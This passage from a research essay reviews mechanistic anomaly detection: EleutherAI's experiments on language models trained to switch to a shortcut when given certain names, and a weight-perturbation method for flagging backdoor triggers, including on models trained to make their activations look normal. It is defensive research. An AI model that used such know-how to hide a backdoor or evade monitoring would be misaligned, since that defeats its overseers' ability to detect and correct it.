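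ARC knows of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently. But it estimates only about a 20% chance that a suitable general guarantee exists, partly because the guarantee would have to hold for every kind of calculation. The example shows that a complete record of a computation can contain the difference between two mechanisms without making it easy to find, which is a good reason to be cautious about concluding that two mechanisms are the same because their attribution scores match. It doesn't show that attributions fail on real networks.

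### Language models that answer differently for different names

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI tested attribution-based detection on language models with two known ways of answering. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other topics. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like" names), and to use a shortcut that was only sometimes right when it contained a name from another group ("Bob-like" names).

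An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in each group. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to flag the Bob-like cases among hard questions with 12 other names from each group.

For each attention head, the attribution detectors used attribution patching to estimate how replacing the head's output with its average would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. They therefore traced the model's output, not a hidden neuron. The activation detectors used the residual stream. Both kinds used the same two scoring rules. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the normal inputs, relative to how much those inputs vary. The local outlier factor measures how isolated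 an input is compared with its nearest neighbours. The average AUCs were:

| Model | Scoring rule | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

The small advantages for attributions on Mistral probably don't mean much. In a separate account of the experiments, EleutherAI reports the opposite order with the Mahalanobis distance, 0.871 for activations and 0.805 for attributions. Activations also did best when the detectors could use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.84 for the best attribution method. In a short summary of the project, EleutherAI concluded that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

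Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, with the Mahalanobis distance, activations scored 0.988 and attributions 0.666 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, activations scored only 0.568 and attributions 0.908. Across tasks and layers, the AUCs of an activation detector and an attribution detector had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for pairs of activation-based detectors. So the attributions seem to contain some different information, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve the average.

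The shortcut often gives the right answer, so a model can give the same answer in either mode. On Mistral, the attribution detector with the local outlier factor scored 0.844 on questions where the two modes agree and 0.840 where they disagree, which is more favourable to attributions than the averages suggest. The detector could therefore often pick out the unusual mode without relying on a wrong answer. However, it may have been detecting the kind of name that triggers the shortcut rather than the shortcut itself.

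The attributions might have done better in a different set-up, because the detectors scored only attention heads and reduced each head to a single effect on the output. In another experiment, EleutherAI used edge attribution patching to compare matching Alice and Bob prompts. On several tasks, an edge between the last two MLP layers seemed to play a large part in switching between the modes. The detectors couldn't have found this edge, because they didn't score MLPs. But finding it required known Bob prompts, which a real detector wouldn't have.

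Llama's lower scores are harder to interpret because the model failed to learn the two modes on some tasks, and a detector can't find an unusual computation that the model never learned. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such failures, but their results for individual tasks still include three of them.

### Tracing behaviour to trusted data

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same weights as its behaviour on a set of trusted inputs, instead of asking which components produced an output.

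Their method has three main steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the trained weights, staying where the model still performs well.
2. For each changed model, record the loss (a measure of error) on every trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, count the original model's own prediction as the right answer.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs. If the correlation is low, flag the new input.

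Suppose a network has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes it call any picture with a small checkerboard pattern an aeroplane. Weight changes that make it worse at recognising some real aeroplanes should also affect its predictions for others, but should have less effect on its response to the checkerboard, which depends on other weights. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on weight changes that barely affect normal inputs, because otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and someone would notice.

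We could apply the same idea to a hidden neuron by recording its activation instead of the loss. In the running example, suppose we make small, independent changes of equal average size to the target's three weights and its bias. These changes affect the activation in proportion to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 1 on A, and to 0, 3.5, 0 and 1 on B. The two activations then have a correlation of 0.58, while their contributions have a cosine similarity of 0.31. The numbers differ because the correlation measures shared dependence on the weights, while the cosine similarity compares which inputs supplied the value. A full test would also change the weights in earlier layers, so it could detect shared sources further back without requiring us to choose how deep to trace.

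On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, the method had an average defence score of 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The score rewards stopping the attack and penalises lost accuracy on clean images. On language models, the AUC was above 0.98 for several types of backdoor, even when the model was trained to make its activations look normal. The main reason for avoiding detectors that rely on activations was that they can fail on such models.

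These results are strong, but backdoors are probably an easy case because an attacker adds them on purpose and they tend to be separate from the rest of the network's computation. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on adversarial and unfamiliar images as preliminary. The method also doesn't identify which neurons or heads were responsible, so it can complement component attributions but not replace them.

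### What a detection result says about attributions

An attribution detector's AUC of 0.85 is weak evidence that attributions are useful if a detector that uses activations also scores 0.85 on the same task. Most attribution scores are calculated from activations, so they can separate two groups of inputs without adding information about how the network used those activations. The best evidence here that attributions sometimes add such information is the sentence task on Mistral, where activations did little better than chance.

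A detector's failure is even harder to interpret. It could mean both kinds of input go through the same computation, but it could also mean the detector scored the wrong components or used a poor baseline. For example, a detector built on RelP scores could miss unusual computation that leads the model to attend to the right word.

A more convincing test for a hidden neuron would use two kinds of input that activate it equally. The first kind would look unusual but activate the neuron through its normal mechanism, and the second would look ordinary but activate it through a mechanism that researchers had trained in. A detector that flagged only the second kind would be responding to the computation, while one that flagged only the first would be responding to how the input looks and could still have a high AUC on an ordinary benchmark.
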